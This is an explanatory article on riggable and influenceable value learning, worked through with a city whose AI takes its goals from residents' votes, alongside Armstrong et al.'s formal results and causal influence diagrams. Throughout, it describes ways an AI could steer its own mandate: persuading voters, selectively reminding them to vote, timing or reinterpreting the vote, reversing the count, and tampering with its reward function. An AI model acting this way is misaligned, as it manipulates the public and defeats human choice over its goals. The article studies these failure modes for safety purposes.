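# Riggable and influenceable value learning when an AI takes its goals from a collective decision

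## How an AI can take its goals from a collective decision

In value learning, an AI system works out its goals from evidence about what people want, because its designers cannot write the goals down in full or think they should not be the ones to choose them. Much of that evidence comes from individuals, such as paid raters who compare a chatbot's answers. Some researchers and companies would like to take it from decisions a group makes together through a vote, a citizens' panel or a public deliberation. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) expect that principled ways of combining many people's views would produce a fairer system that people accept more readily.

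An AI rewarded according to whatever goal the public picks will do better if that goal is easy for it, so it may gain by steering the choice. Researchers call a goal-learning process riggable if the AI's behaviour can shift the expected result. The broader term, influenceable, applies if the AI's behaviour can change the result at all.

### Reward functions, policies and learning processes

Suppose a city's residents will decide whether an AI works on road repair or flood protection. The AI can score up to 10 on road repair, which is easy for it, but only up to 1 on flood protection, which is hard.

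The scores come from reward functions, each a rule that scores every possible course of events and so defines a goal. The city has two candidate reward functions. One might reward sound road surface at the end of five years, and the other might reward homes that stay dry. Both use a common scale, so the AI counts 10 as more than 1, but the scores measure only how well the AI can do by each rule, not what the work is worth to the city. Residents near the river, for example, might give up every smooth road in town for one good levee.

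A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. One policy might have the city's AI wait for the vote and then carry out the winning programme, while another has it send every household photographs of potholes before the vote. Which policy gets more reward depends on which reward function ends up in force. The learning process determines this by turning what has happened so far, including votes, into a probability for each candidate reward function. The simplest learning process gives the majority's choice a probability of 1. Another might turn a 60–40 vote for roads into probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the AI weighs both goals.

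An AI's value source is whatever it learns its goals from, here the residents' vote. The learning process is separate from the source, so two cities with identical votes could end up with AIs that pursue different goals. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options, A, B and C, and three voting methods each pick a different winner from the same ballots. The Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by a single vote. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time and finds a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), so it discards the narrowest of the three majorities and elects B.

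Chatbot developers use the same parts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model, typically a neural network, to those comparisons. They then train a policy to score highly on the reward model. Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, starts instead from a written list of principles. A language model uses some of the principles to judge which of two answers is better, and developers fit the reward model to its judgements. Whoever writes the principles therefore supplies the value source, and the method does not require the writer to be a company.

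### A constitution from about 1,000 Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public participation in AI, tried this with the American public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the procedure. The researchers used a survey firm to recruit 1,002 US adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

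Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how the organisers invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an open-source platform for online deliberation, to vote on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add statements of their own for others to vote on. The organisers provided 21 seed statements, seven of which they took more or less from Anthropic's existing principles. In all, participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

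Then came a good deal of sifting. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, along with statements they thought a constitution could not put into effect ("The AI should report illegal activity" went for this reason). That left 275. Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and the team scored each statement *s* by multiplying together the estimated chance of agreement in each group *g*:

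$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

GAC stands for group-aware consensus. Multiplying the groups' agreement rates protects minorities, since a statement that one group strongly supports and the other rejects gets a low score however large the first group is. The effective cut-off of 0.723 was high enough to exclude a statement with 90% agreement in one group and 80% in the other, which scores 0.72. The cut-off had a practical basis and has no democratic meaning. The team counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number, mainly because they expected training to go more smoothly with a document of similar length and density.

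Team members merged overlapping statements by hand and reworded each one as an instruction to a model, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one public and one written by Anthropic. The two constitutions shared roughly half their concepts, but the public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did about as well as the other at language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution, so the evidence that the model adopted the public's principles is only suggestive.

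The public wrote most of the principles and ranked them by vote. The organisers decided who counted as the public, where to set the cut-off and how to word the final text. Anthropic also kept the decision about its product. By its own account, the Claude model then in service used the rival constitution, which Anthropic had written itself. The current document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), lists "several Claude models" among its authors. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, objects that Anthropic makes the decisions under this constitution, and that such a thorough document makes questions look settled when they should stay open to the public.

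### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. Some earlier changes to it drew on pilot studies with around 1,000 people, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Collective alignment*, in August 2025. The company recruited about 1,000 English readers living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States.

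These participants each saw between five and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected because the right answer was open to dispute. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt and explained their rankings, but did not vote on rules or review the Spec itself. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

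OpenAI tried two ways of turning the gaps into proposals. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked the drafts against participants' written reasons. In the other, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and kept whatever brought the Spec's rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI staff then weighed all the proposals against safety policy and products already under way. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside.

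One of the rejections is directly relevant to steering. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short news summary, reports that participants showed substantial support for more tailored political content, but OpenAI rejected it because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. The company did clarify that political content for a broad audience is acceptable. OpenAI's October Model Spec (2025) includes wording to that effect and still bars material designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or groups. If the company had treated the survey as binding, it might have had to loosen a rule that protects later votes from influence by its own models.

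Even an adopted change affects the model only indirectly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a broad group of staff approves the final text, and that training can lag behind it and sometimes teaches behaviour the Spec rules out. Anthropic's experiment put the public's sentences, lightly edited, directly into the training procedure, whereas OpenAI's participants supplied evidence to a committee.

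### Input before training and votes that continue

In both exercises, people gave their views once, and the developer then trained a model or revised a document. Most exercises today work this way. When people give their views only once, before training, the future model cannot influence them because it does not exist yet. An AI can influence the people whose views shape its goals if they keep voting while it acts, as would happen if a city polled its residents every year about what its AI should do next.

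Work on public input in 2026 has not moved far in that direction. In January, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, released about 15,000 criteria for judging answers to 986 prompts, which participants in an OpenAI survey had written and rated. They tested the criteria on 982 people, some from the first survey and some new. When two answers differed in score, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. Hitzig and colleagues used the dataset to compare existing models, not to set the goals of a new one. Other proposals from 2026 concern the governance of AI in general. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly on how fast the technology should advance, and the campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants citizen deliberation included in international negotiations.

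*Community Models*, a follow-up by CIP, comes closer to a continuing vote. Groups of Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and people returning from long prison terms each wrote a constitution through Polis. Each time the model answers, it analyses the question in the light of the constitution, drafts a reply, checks the draft against the principles and revises it. A community could therefore, in principle, vote again and change the system's behaviour without retraining. The groups did not use their chatbots much. CIP concluded that collective rules suit systems that no single person can control, such as a school district's tutoring software or a hospital's triage. A city's public works would fit that description too.

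The line between one-off and continuing input is also less firm than it looks. OpenAI has consulted the public more than once, and between rounds its models talked with a large part of that public. Developers who collect new feedback during training, or who train on users' approval, already rely on judgments from people the model has talked to. In the August survey itself, OpenAI's models wrote the responses that participants ranked and drafted some of the proposed changes. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that those models, unlike the city's AI, stood to gain from one outcome over another.

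### Where the city's AI could steer

Suppose that residents, left to themselves, are equally likely to choose roads or floods. The AI can then expect a score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. If the pothole photographs raise the chance of a vote for roads to 90%, the expected score becomes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1. The extra 3.6 comes entirely from the change in the vote.

Photographs influence what voters think, and so would a helpful answer to a resident's question about drainage that happens to dwell on the cost. Human organisers face a milder form of the problem when they choose what to show people first. Huang and colleagues thought their seed statements had probably made little difference because participants went on to see so many others, but they had no stake in the outcome.

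The AI could change who takes part without changing anyone's opinion. If it sends out the reminders, it can send more of them to car commuters than to households by the river. Such a choice can look ordinary, as both real exercises show. Anthropic's team screened out people who knew nothing of generative AI, and OpenAI required English. Both had practical reasons, but each filter removed some people's views from the result.

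An AI that can hurry a consultation or find reasons to delay it can also influence the result without persuading or excluding anyone. A vote held at the end of a dry summer, when the roads are cracked and the river is low, will probably go differently from one held the week after a flood.

Finally, someone has to interpret the result. If the residents vote for "safer streets", that could mean better surfaces or streets that don't flood, and an AI that would get 10 points under one reading and 1 under the other has a reason to prefer the reading worth 10. Collective decisions leave plenty of room for interpretation, because somebody has to merge the statements, set the cut-off and turn a ranking into a rule. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not taken its final proposals back to the participants, so its interpretation may differ from what they intended.

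## Rigging and influencing defined

Pothole photographs, selective reminders and a well-chosen polling date all raise the chance that the city's AI ends up with the easy goal. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) defined this kind of steering mathematically in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. "Online" here means that the agent learns its goal while pursuing it, so it can optimise people's answers too. They also described a subtler manipulation, in which the agent gets a goal that suits it without changing how likely each goal is.

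### Histories and expected goals

In their model an agent acts, observes what happens, acts again, and stops after *n* turns. The complete record is a history:

$$h = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_n o_n$$

The city's AI might write to a panel of residents (an action, *a*) and read the reply (an observation, *o*). The environment, μ, gives the probability of each observation. The AI does not know which environment it is in, so its prior, ξ, assigns a probability to each possible environment. A reward function *R* scores the complete history, *h*, and a learning process ρ uses that history to assign each candidate reward function the probability P(*R* | *h*, ρ).

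Nearly anything counts as a learning process under this definition. *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's plain-language introduction to the paper, gives the example of an AI that writes a goal on the ground and then takes its instructions from what it wrote. The further definitions are meant to separate cases like that from real learning.

Weighting each candidate by its probability gives the expected reward function:

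$$e_\rho(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$$

If the learning process weights each reward function by its share of a 60–40 vote for roads, the expected reward function is 0.6 *R*<sub>road</sub> + 0.4 *R*<sub>flood</sub>.

An agent that maximises reward chooses the policy π with the highest value:

$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R(h)$$

In this formula, the history *h* both determines the agent's goal and is scored against that goal. A policy can therefore reach a high value either by pursuing the assigned goal well or by bringing about a history that assigns a goal the agent was going to do well at anyway.

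### The two definitions

A learning process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the agent's policy makes no difference to the expected reward function it will end up with. With *h*<sub>m</sub> standing for the first *m* turns, the following sum has to be the same for every policy π:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,e_\rho(h)$$

The pothole photographs fail this test because they move the expected reward function from an even split to 0.9 *R*<sub>road</sub> + 0.1 *R*<sub>flood</sub>. Opening a sealed ballot box passes, even though it makes the AI certain of its goal, because the reward functions it might learn, weighted by their probabilities, average to the one it expected beforehand.

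Uninfluenceable is a stronger condition, under which the goal depends only on the environment. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives each goal a probability in each environment, such that for every *R* and every complete history *h*:

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

The last factor is what the AI has learned about which environment it is in. Its actions can improve that knowledge, but they cannot change η or which environment it is in.

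Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and the proof is short. Whatever the AI plans to do, its future beliefs about the environment must average out to its present ones, since otherwise it should have changed its mind already. Averaging both sides of the equation over future histories therefore gives

$$\sum_h P(h\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\,P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_m,\xi)$$

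and the right-hand side does not contain π.

An uninfluenceable process can still teach the AI the wrong goal. In Armstrong's introduction, an AI meets two guards, one truthful and one a liar, and asks one of them at random what humans prefer. If it takes the answer as final, it has learned a fact about what that guard says, even if he is the liar. Similarly, a city could bind its AI to the decision of last year's panel, whose members had misread the flood maps.

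### Asking one of two citizen panels

The paper's running example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and decides by asking one parent. Banking is worth 10 and medicine 1. In the city's version, the AI may consult only one of two panels, north or south. The panel it asks will answer "roads" or "floods", and that answer becomes the AI's goal with probability 1. Road repair scores 10 and flood protection 1, as before.

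There are four possible environments, one for each pair of answers. In RF, north would say roads and south would say floods, and RR, FR and FF are named the same way. The learning process stays the same throughout, and only the AI's prior over the four environments changes.

Suppose the panels always agree, and RR and FF each have probability 1/2. Let η assign roads to RR and floods to FF. If either panel answers "roads", only RR remains possible, so η gives roads with certainty, as the learning process does. The same holds for "floods". The process is uninfluenceable because the panels had settled on the same answer before the AI asked, and the AI's choice of panel affects only which one tells it that answer.

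Now suppose the two panels answer independently, each with a 50% chance of either answer, so all four environments have probability 1/4. Asking the north panel gives an expected reward function of ½ *R*<sub>road</sub> + ½ *R*<sub>flood</sub>. Asking the south panel or tossing a coin to choose between the panels gives the same result, so the process is unriggable.

It is influenceable all the same, and a contradiction in RF proves it. If north says "roads", RR and RF are equally likely and the AI is certain of roads. A suitable η would therefore have to satisfy

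$$\tfrac12 P(R_{\text{road}}\mid\eta,RR)+\tfrac12 P(R_{\text{road}}\mid\eta,RF)=1$$

Both probabilities must be 1, so η assigns roads to RF. But if south says "floods", RF and FF are equally likely and the AI is certain of floods, so by the same reasoning η assigns floods to RF. No rule can do both. When the panels disagree, the goal is undetermined until the AI picks a panel.

Finally, suppose the AI knows that north will say roads and south will say floods, so RF has probability 1. Asking north gives *R*<sub>road</sub> and asking south gives *R*<sub>flood</sub>. These differ, so the process is riggable, and an AI that maximises reward will ask north and get a reward of 10 instead of 1. It learns nothing by asking, since it could already predict the reply, but the reply still determines its reward function under the rule.

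A small change in what an AI can do may be enough to make a process riggable. *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a post by Armstrong that the paper cites, describes a forum bot that earns reward for admitting users who know a password. (Wireheading is an agent's tampering with the source of its own reward.) While the bot can send only one fixed message asking for the password, the process works as intended. Once it can send any message, its best policy is to tell everyone the password and let them in. A city makes a similar change when it lets its AI write to a panel in its own words instead of sending the clerk's standard letter.

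### Reversing the count without changing the odds

Influence without rigging can still be harmful, although the 50/50 panels might suggest otherwise. In the paper's counterexample, an agent is about to play chess. A coin toss decides its side, and its reward function gives 1 if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions but not the sides, so that an agent playing white gets 1 if white fails to win. Each reward function still has a probability of 1/2, so the process is unriggable. Because losing is much easier than winning, the agent makes the swap and then loses on purpose.

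The same can happen with a vote. Suppose the coming winter is equally likely to be wet or frosty. In a wet winter the river is high, so flood protection is hard (score 1) and road repair is easy (score 10), and the residents vote for flood protection because they are worried about the river. In a frosty winter ice breaks up the roads, so road repair scores 1 and flood protection scores 10, and the residents vote for road repair. In both cases they choose the job that most needs doing, and an AI that counts their votes correctly scores 1.

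In the autumn, before anyone knows what the winter will be like, the AI has one chance to set the counting software to reverse the result.

| | Wet winter | Frosty winter | Expected reward function | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct count | Floods, 1 | Roads, 1 | ½ *R*<sub>road</sub> + ½ *R*<sub>flood</sub> | 1 |
| Reversed count | Roads, 10 | Floods, 10 | ½ *R*<sub>road</sub> + ½ *R*<sub>flood</sub> | 10 |

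The expected reward function is the same in both rows, and the AI can't affect the result after the autumn, so the process is unriggable. Yet the residents get the opposite of what they voted for every time. Unriggability keeps the average of the goals fixed, but the AI's score depends on which goal goes with which winter, and reversing the count changes only that pairing. The same tampering would be rigging if it happened a few weeks later, with a wet winter already forecast, because the floods goal would then be certain and reversing the count would make the roads goal certain instead.

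In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), the researcher Ryan Carey compared these properties to treatment effects in statistics. He guessed that an uninfluenceable process is like a treatment with no effect on any individual, and an unriggable one is like a treatment with no effect on average. A drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half by the same amount has an average effect of zero, even though it affects every patient.

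An AI may also influence a decision without rigging it in order to save time. *Rigged reward learning*, an earlier post that set out the distinction and originally called rigging "bias", describes a household robot waiting an hour for its owner to choose between tidying and cooking. The robot thinks each choice is equally likely, so if it sets its own switch at random now, it keeps the same odds and gains an hour's work. The city's AI could similarly toss a coin in March instead of waiting for the vote in June, which would not favour the easy goal but would leave the residents with no say.

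### When the two properties coincide

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the paper's Theorem 4 gives a partial converse. For any unriggable process ρ, there is an uninfluenceable process ρ′ with the same expected reward function after every history. Constructing ρ′ may require a larger set of environments, but the new prior predicts the same observations. Because an agent's value depends only on the expected reward function, the same policies are best under both processes.

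The independent panels show how this works. No η could reproduce the learning process using the two goals on the ballot, but one can match its expected reward function using other goals:

| Panels' answers | Goal that η′ assigns |
|---|---|
| Both roads | 3/2 *R*<sub>road</sub> − ½ *R*<sub>flood</sub> |
| One of each | ½ *R*<sub>road</sub> + ½ *R*<sub>flood</sub> |
| Both floods | 3/2 *R*<sub>flood</sub> − ½ *R*<sub>road</sub> |

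If north says "roads", the first two rows are equally likely and their average is *R*<sub>road</sub>, so the AI acts as it would have under the original process. But when both panels want roads, the AI's "true" goal now includes a penalty for flood protection that neither panel asked for.

Sometimes the construction also needs environments that could not exist. In one variant, the parents write down their answers, the child picks a parent, and both answers are then revealed. The child now knows which of the four real environments it is in, so the averaging trick no longer works. Armstrong and colleagues restore it by adding twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written.

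This limits the theorem's usefulness to a city. The reversed count is unriggable, so it too has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same best policy, which is to reverse the count. But that counterpart has to include environments in which tampering with the software in autumn changes the winter weather. An uninfluenceable process is reassuring only if the environments in its model could exist.

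Armstrong's follow-up post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, gives a more intuitive example, in which a ghost has an opinion on the child's career and speaks through whichever parent the child asks. The child would hear "banker" and "doctor" exactly as often as from two independent parents, each equally likely to give either answer, but now the child has a single fact to discover, which is what the ghost thinks.

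The two set-ups differ once the child learns more. Finding the ghost's diary would shift its expectations of both parents equally, whereas finding the mother's diary would shift only its expectations of her. For the panels, the process is unriggable only while RF and FR are equally probable. Suppose the AI reads minutes that put the chance of "floods" from the south panel at 60%, with north still at 50/50. Asking south is now worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6, and asking north is worth 5.5, so the AI asks north. The definition covers every partial history, so a process in which the AI might come across such minutes was already riggable before it read them. Real panels leave plenty of evidence about how they lean, so RF and FR are very unlikely to remain exactly equally probable given all that evidence, unless something common to both panels explains it.

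Neither property protects people from an AI whose goal is already fixed. A critical comment under *Learning and manipulating learning* considers an agent that will certainly be scored on how much its human teacher smiles. Nothing the agent does can change that goal, so the learning process is both unriggable and uninfluenceable, but the agent still has an incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The commenter thought this made the paper's approach a probable dead end without further constraints. That seems too harsh here, since a city does need to know whether its AI can choose its own goal. But if a city set "residents' satisfaction" as the goal and measured it by survey, it would protect the choice of goal without protecting residents from an AI that manipulates them to get better survey answers.

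The model also leaves out goals that shift as people change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) extends the standard mathematics of sequential decisions to people whose reward functions change over time and in response to the AI. It compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that all of them may either allow undesirable influence or be too risk-averse to be practical.

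### Accepting a certain loss

Rigging can lead an agent to act in a way that scores worse on every goal it might have. In the example where the AI already knows the panels' different answers, suppose that consulting the north panel delays all work and lowers the score by one point whichever goal is in force.

| | Road score | Flood score | Goal adopted | Score received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask north | 9 | 0 | Roads | 9 |
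| Ask south | 10 | 1 | Floods | 1 |

Asking south is better for both roads (10 against 9) and flood protection (1 against 0). The AI still asks north, because the 9 for roads from asking north is more than the 1 for flood protection from asking south. A resident who wanted good roads and one who wanted dry homes could both justifiably complain.

In the paper's terms, one policy sacrifices reward with certainty relative to another if, from some point in the history, every outcome it could lead to is worse than every outcome the other could lead to, according to every candidate reward function. Proposition 6 shows that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this.

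The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that an optimal policy makes such a sacrifice. Each reward function gets a threshold below every score the better policy could achieve and above every score the worse one could. A mixture of reward functions gets the same mixture of their thresholds. Because the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same expected reward function and therefore the same expected threshold. The better policy's value is above that threshold and the worse policy's is below it, so the worse policy cannot be optimal.

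Theorem 7 covers riggable processes. A process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces the goals with other goals and keeps the machinery that chooses between them. (Technically the map must be affine, meaning that a mixture of two old goals becomes the same mixture of the two new ones.)

The proof constructs the bad relabelling directly. If a process is riggable, then at some point two actions lead to different expected goals. In the simplest case, the first action leads to goal A and the second to goal B. The proof replaces these goals with new versions, so that A gives a score of 1 after the first action and 2 after the second, while B gives −1 after the first and 0 after the second. Both goals give one point more after the second action, but the agent takes the first, because it leads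 to goal A and a score of 1, while the second leads to goal B and a score of 0.

The theorem shows that if a vote is riggable, the same voting procedure would produce a guaranteed loss on some other ballot, which matters to a city that plans to reuse the procedure every year. The riggable vote itself need not cause a loss. Without the one-point delay, asking north lowers the score on neither goal, and the only harm is that the AI has picked its own job.

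### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a version of the parent example. Each agent moves around a twelve-square grid. Money lies one step north of its starting square and is worth 10 to a banker, while a stethoscope one step south is worth 1 to a doctor. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward. If the agent asks neither parent, its goal stays evenly split between the two careers.

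The agents learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, with 1,000 training runs for each set-up. The standard agent takes its goal from the first parent it asks. A comparison agent uses whatever goal the mother would give, whether or not it asks her. Her answer also counts as the correct one when judging both agents.

| Parents' answers | Standard agent's policy | Score by its own reckoning | True score | Comparison agent |
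|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks mother, takes money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, 50/50 | Asks father, obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree, 50/50 | Asks father, obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first set-up, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, so visiting her gives it no new information. It still takes five turns to visit her and come back for the money, because only her spoken answer makes banking its goal. Going straight to the money would earn only 4.9 by its own estimate, since half its goal would still be medicine. The trip lowers its reward by 0.4.

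The second result is more worrying because the agent avoids asking its parents even though it knows both would say "doctor". If it asked, it could earn at most 0.7. If it goes for the money without asking, its expected reward is half of 10, minus the 0.1 penalty. Judged by the doctor goal alone, it earns only the penalty. The parents agree, as the panels did in the uninfluenceable case, but here the agent can change its expected goal by not asking. A city would give its AI the same option if it split the budget evenly whenever the AI failed to consult anyone.

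With independent parents, the process is unriggable, and the agent asks the nearer one. By its own measure, it scores 9.7 or 0.7 with equal probability, an average of 5.2. But the mother disagrees with the father half the time, and the agent then fetches the wrong object and truly scores −0.3. Its true average score is therefore 2.45, the mean of 5.2 and −0.3.

That last figure depends on the decision to treat the mother as correct. If the designers had been happy with either parent's answer, asking the father would have been sensible and 5.2 would have been the true score. The −0.1 does not depend on that decision, because both parents wanted a doctor. The experiments are modest evidence, since the agents have only 36 possible states and learn roughly what one could calculate by hand. They do show that an ordinary learning algorithm finds these policies without any special encouragement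 to cheat.

### An algebraic repair and its cost

Since unriggability is an equation, a designer can force it to hold. In an appendix the paper does so by adding a correction to whatever goal the agent learns. The designer picks a default policy and calculates the expected reward function it would lead to, *e*<sub>0</sub>. If the agent takes a different action *a*, which leads to the expected reward function *e*<sub>a</sub>, and then learns the goal *R*, it receives the goal

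$$R' = R + (e_0 - e_a)$$

When there are several turns, the designer repeats the correction at each one. The agent can no longer shift the expected reward function, because the correction cancels any shift.

The repair works well when the AI already knows the panels' different answers. If the default is to ask south, *e*<sub>0</sub> is *R*<sub>flood</sub>. An AI that asks north learns *R*<sub>road</sub>, and the correction adds *R*<sub>flood</sub> − *R*<sub>road</sub>, which leaves *R*<sub>flood</sub>. The AI ends up with the goal of flood protection whichever panel it asks, so it gains nothing by choosing between them.

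The trouble starts when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose that by default the AI starts on the roads without consulting anyone, so *e*<sub>0</sub> is *R*<sub>road</sub>. It could instead hold a vote that is equally likely to go either way, which makes *e*<sub>a</sub> an even split. The correction for holding the vote is then ½ *R*<sub>road</sub> − ½ *R*<sub>flood</sub>. If floods win, the AI's goal becomes ½ *R*<sub>road</sub> + ½ *R*<sub>flood</sub>, an even compromise that the voters had just rejected. If roads win, it becomes

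$$\tfrac32 R_{\text{road}}-\tfrac12 R_{\text{flood}}$$

The two results average out to *R*<sub>road</sub>, as the repair requires. But a vote for better roads gives the AI a goal with a negative weight on flood protection, and no mixture of the options on the ballot has a negative weight. The AI gains half a point for every point of flood protection the city loses, so it has a reason to let the levees decay.

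The repair also doesn't stop the AI from reversing the result of the count, because both settings of the software lead to the same expected reward function and the correction is therefore zero.

Any design of this kind requires people to settle its details before the AI starts work, including the default policy and what counts as "asking" a "panel". This is a problem if the public wants to keep changing how it decides. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. They leave open whether a compromise could be "almost unriggable" and still easy to revise.

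## Locating the incentive in a causal diagram

Riggability is a property of a whole learning process, so a city that finds its vote riggable still has to work out whether the problem lies in the photographs, the reminders or the counting software. A causal influence diagram can help because it divides the AI's situation into parts and shows which parts can affect which others. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, points out that drawing one doesn't require a full understanding of the AI's internal workings. Researchers have used such diagrams to study deception, manipulation and the political polarisation caused by recommender systems, according to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026).

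### Nodes, arrows and the path test

The diagram has nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, and diamond-shaped utility nodes stand for the rewards it tries to maximise. Round chance nodes stand for everything else. A solid arrow means that one node can affect another, while a dotted arrow into a decision node means that the agent can observe the node at the arrow's start when it decides.

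*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The recommendation is the decision and the person's fitness is the utility. Physical activity affects both fitness and the step count on a tracker, but the system observes only the step count, so the dotted arrow runs from the step count to the recommendation.

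An agent has a control incentive over something, X, if it can affect X and its reward depends on how it does so. The formal definition comes from *Agent Incentives* (2021). Let the agent follow its best policy, π*, and then suppose that X alone takes the value it would have had after some other action, *a*. There is a control incentive over X if, for some *a*, this changes the expected total reward, *U*:

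$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_a}]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]$$

The path test checks for this possibility without any numbers. In a diagram with one decision, a control incentive over X is possible only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows, runs from the decision through X to a utility node. For an agent that acts many times, the choice of a whole policy can count as the one decision. In the calorie system, the step count is useful information, but no directed path leads to it from the recommendation, so the system has no incentive to distort it. Likewise, the city's AI might score more in a wet winter than in a frosty one, but it has no control incentive over the weather.

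The test can rule out an incentive but cannot prove one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. With the two independent panels, for example, a path runs from the AI's choice of panel through the resulting goal to its reward, yet the AI expects the same score whichever panel it asks. For any diagram with such a path, some set of numbers would produce an incentive, so finding a path is a reason to do the calculation.

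### Rocks, diamonds and a reward function within reach

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, applied the test to an agent that can change its own reward function. Their example is a small grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. At each step *t* the agent receives

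$$R_t=\Theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in goal area})+\Theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in goal area})$$

Each Θ is either +1 or −1 and has its own tile in the grid. If the agent steps on a Θ's tile, that Θ changes sign. Another tile represents the user, and stepping on it sets both Θs to the values the designers want. The reward function starts out wrong, favouring rocks over diamonds.

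| Reward function | Rock | Diamond | What pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, by mistake | +1 | −1 | Collecting rocks |
| After a visit to the user | −1 | +1 | Collecting diamonds |
| After tampering | +1 | +1 | Collecting both |

A standard agent, which maximises the reward it actually receives, sets both values to +1 and collects both kinds of object. Neither the original mistake nor the user's correction would have rewarded both kinds. A rock and a diamond in the goal area then earn the agent 2 points per step, although the pair is worth nothing by the designers' measure. Everitt and colleagues derived this result from the rules of the grid rather than from an experiment, so it describes a perfect maximiser.

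In the diagram, two arrows lead to the reward, one from the state of the grid and one from the reward function. The designers want the agent to use the path action → grid → reward. The path action → reward function → reward makes tampering possible. (One of their remedies is an agent that judges its plans by the reward function it has now.)

The grid's rules do not distinguish tampering from ordinary movement, so the designers have to declare that two tiles count as the reward function and that the agent must neither step on them nor avoid the user. Likewise, a city has to decide which kinds of influence on a vote it will allow before it can call any influence steering.

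### The diagram for a vote

In the city's diagram, the mandate takes the place of the reward function. The mandate is the instruction that people understand the vote to have given the AI. Arrows run from the AI's action to residents' opinions, turnout and the interpretation of the result, all of which lead to the mandate. The mandate leads to the reward because it determines whether the AI earns points for roads or for flood protection.

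The legitimate path avoids the mandate and runs through the physical city, where the AI earns reward by doing the work.

| Path | Example |
|---|---|
| Action → city → reward | The AI resurfaces a road |
| Action → opinions → mandate → reward | It sends out photographs of potholes |
| Action → turnout → mandate → reward | It reminds car commuters to vote |
| Action → interpretation → mandate → reward | It reads "safer streets" as better surfaces |

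The path test also detects the reversed count, which unriggability allows, because a path runs from the AI's action through the counting software to the mandate and then to the reward. A city that cut every path from the AI to the mandate would prevent this trick and the others.

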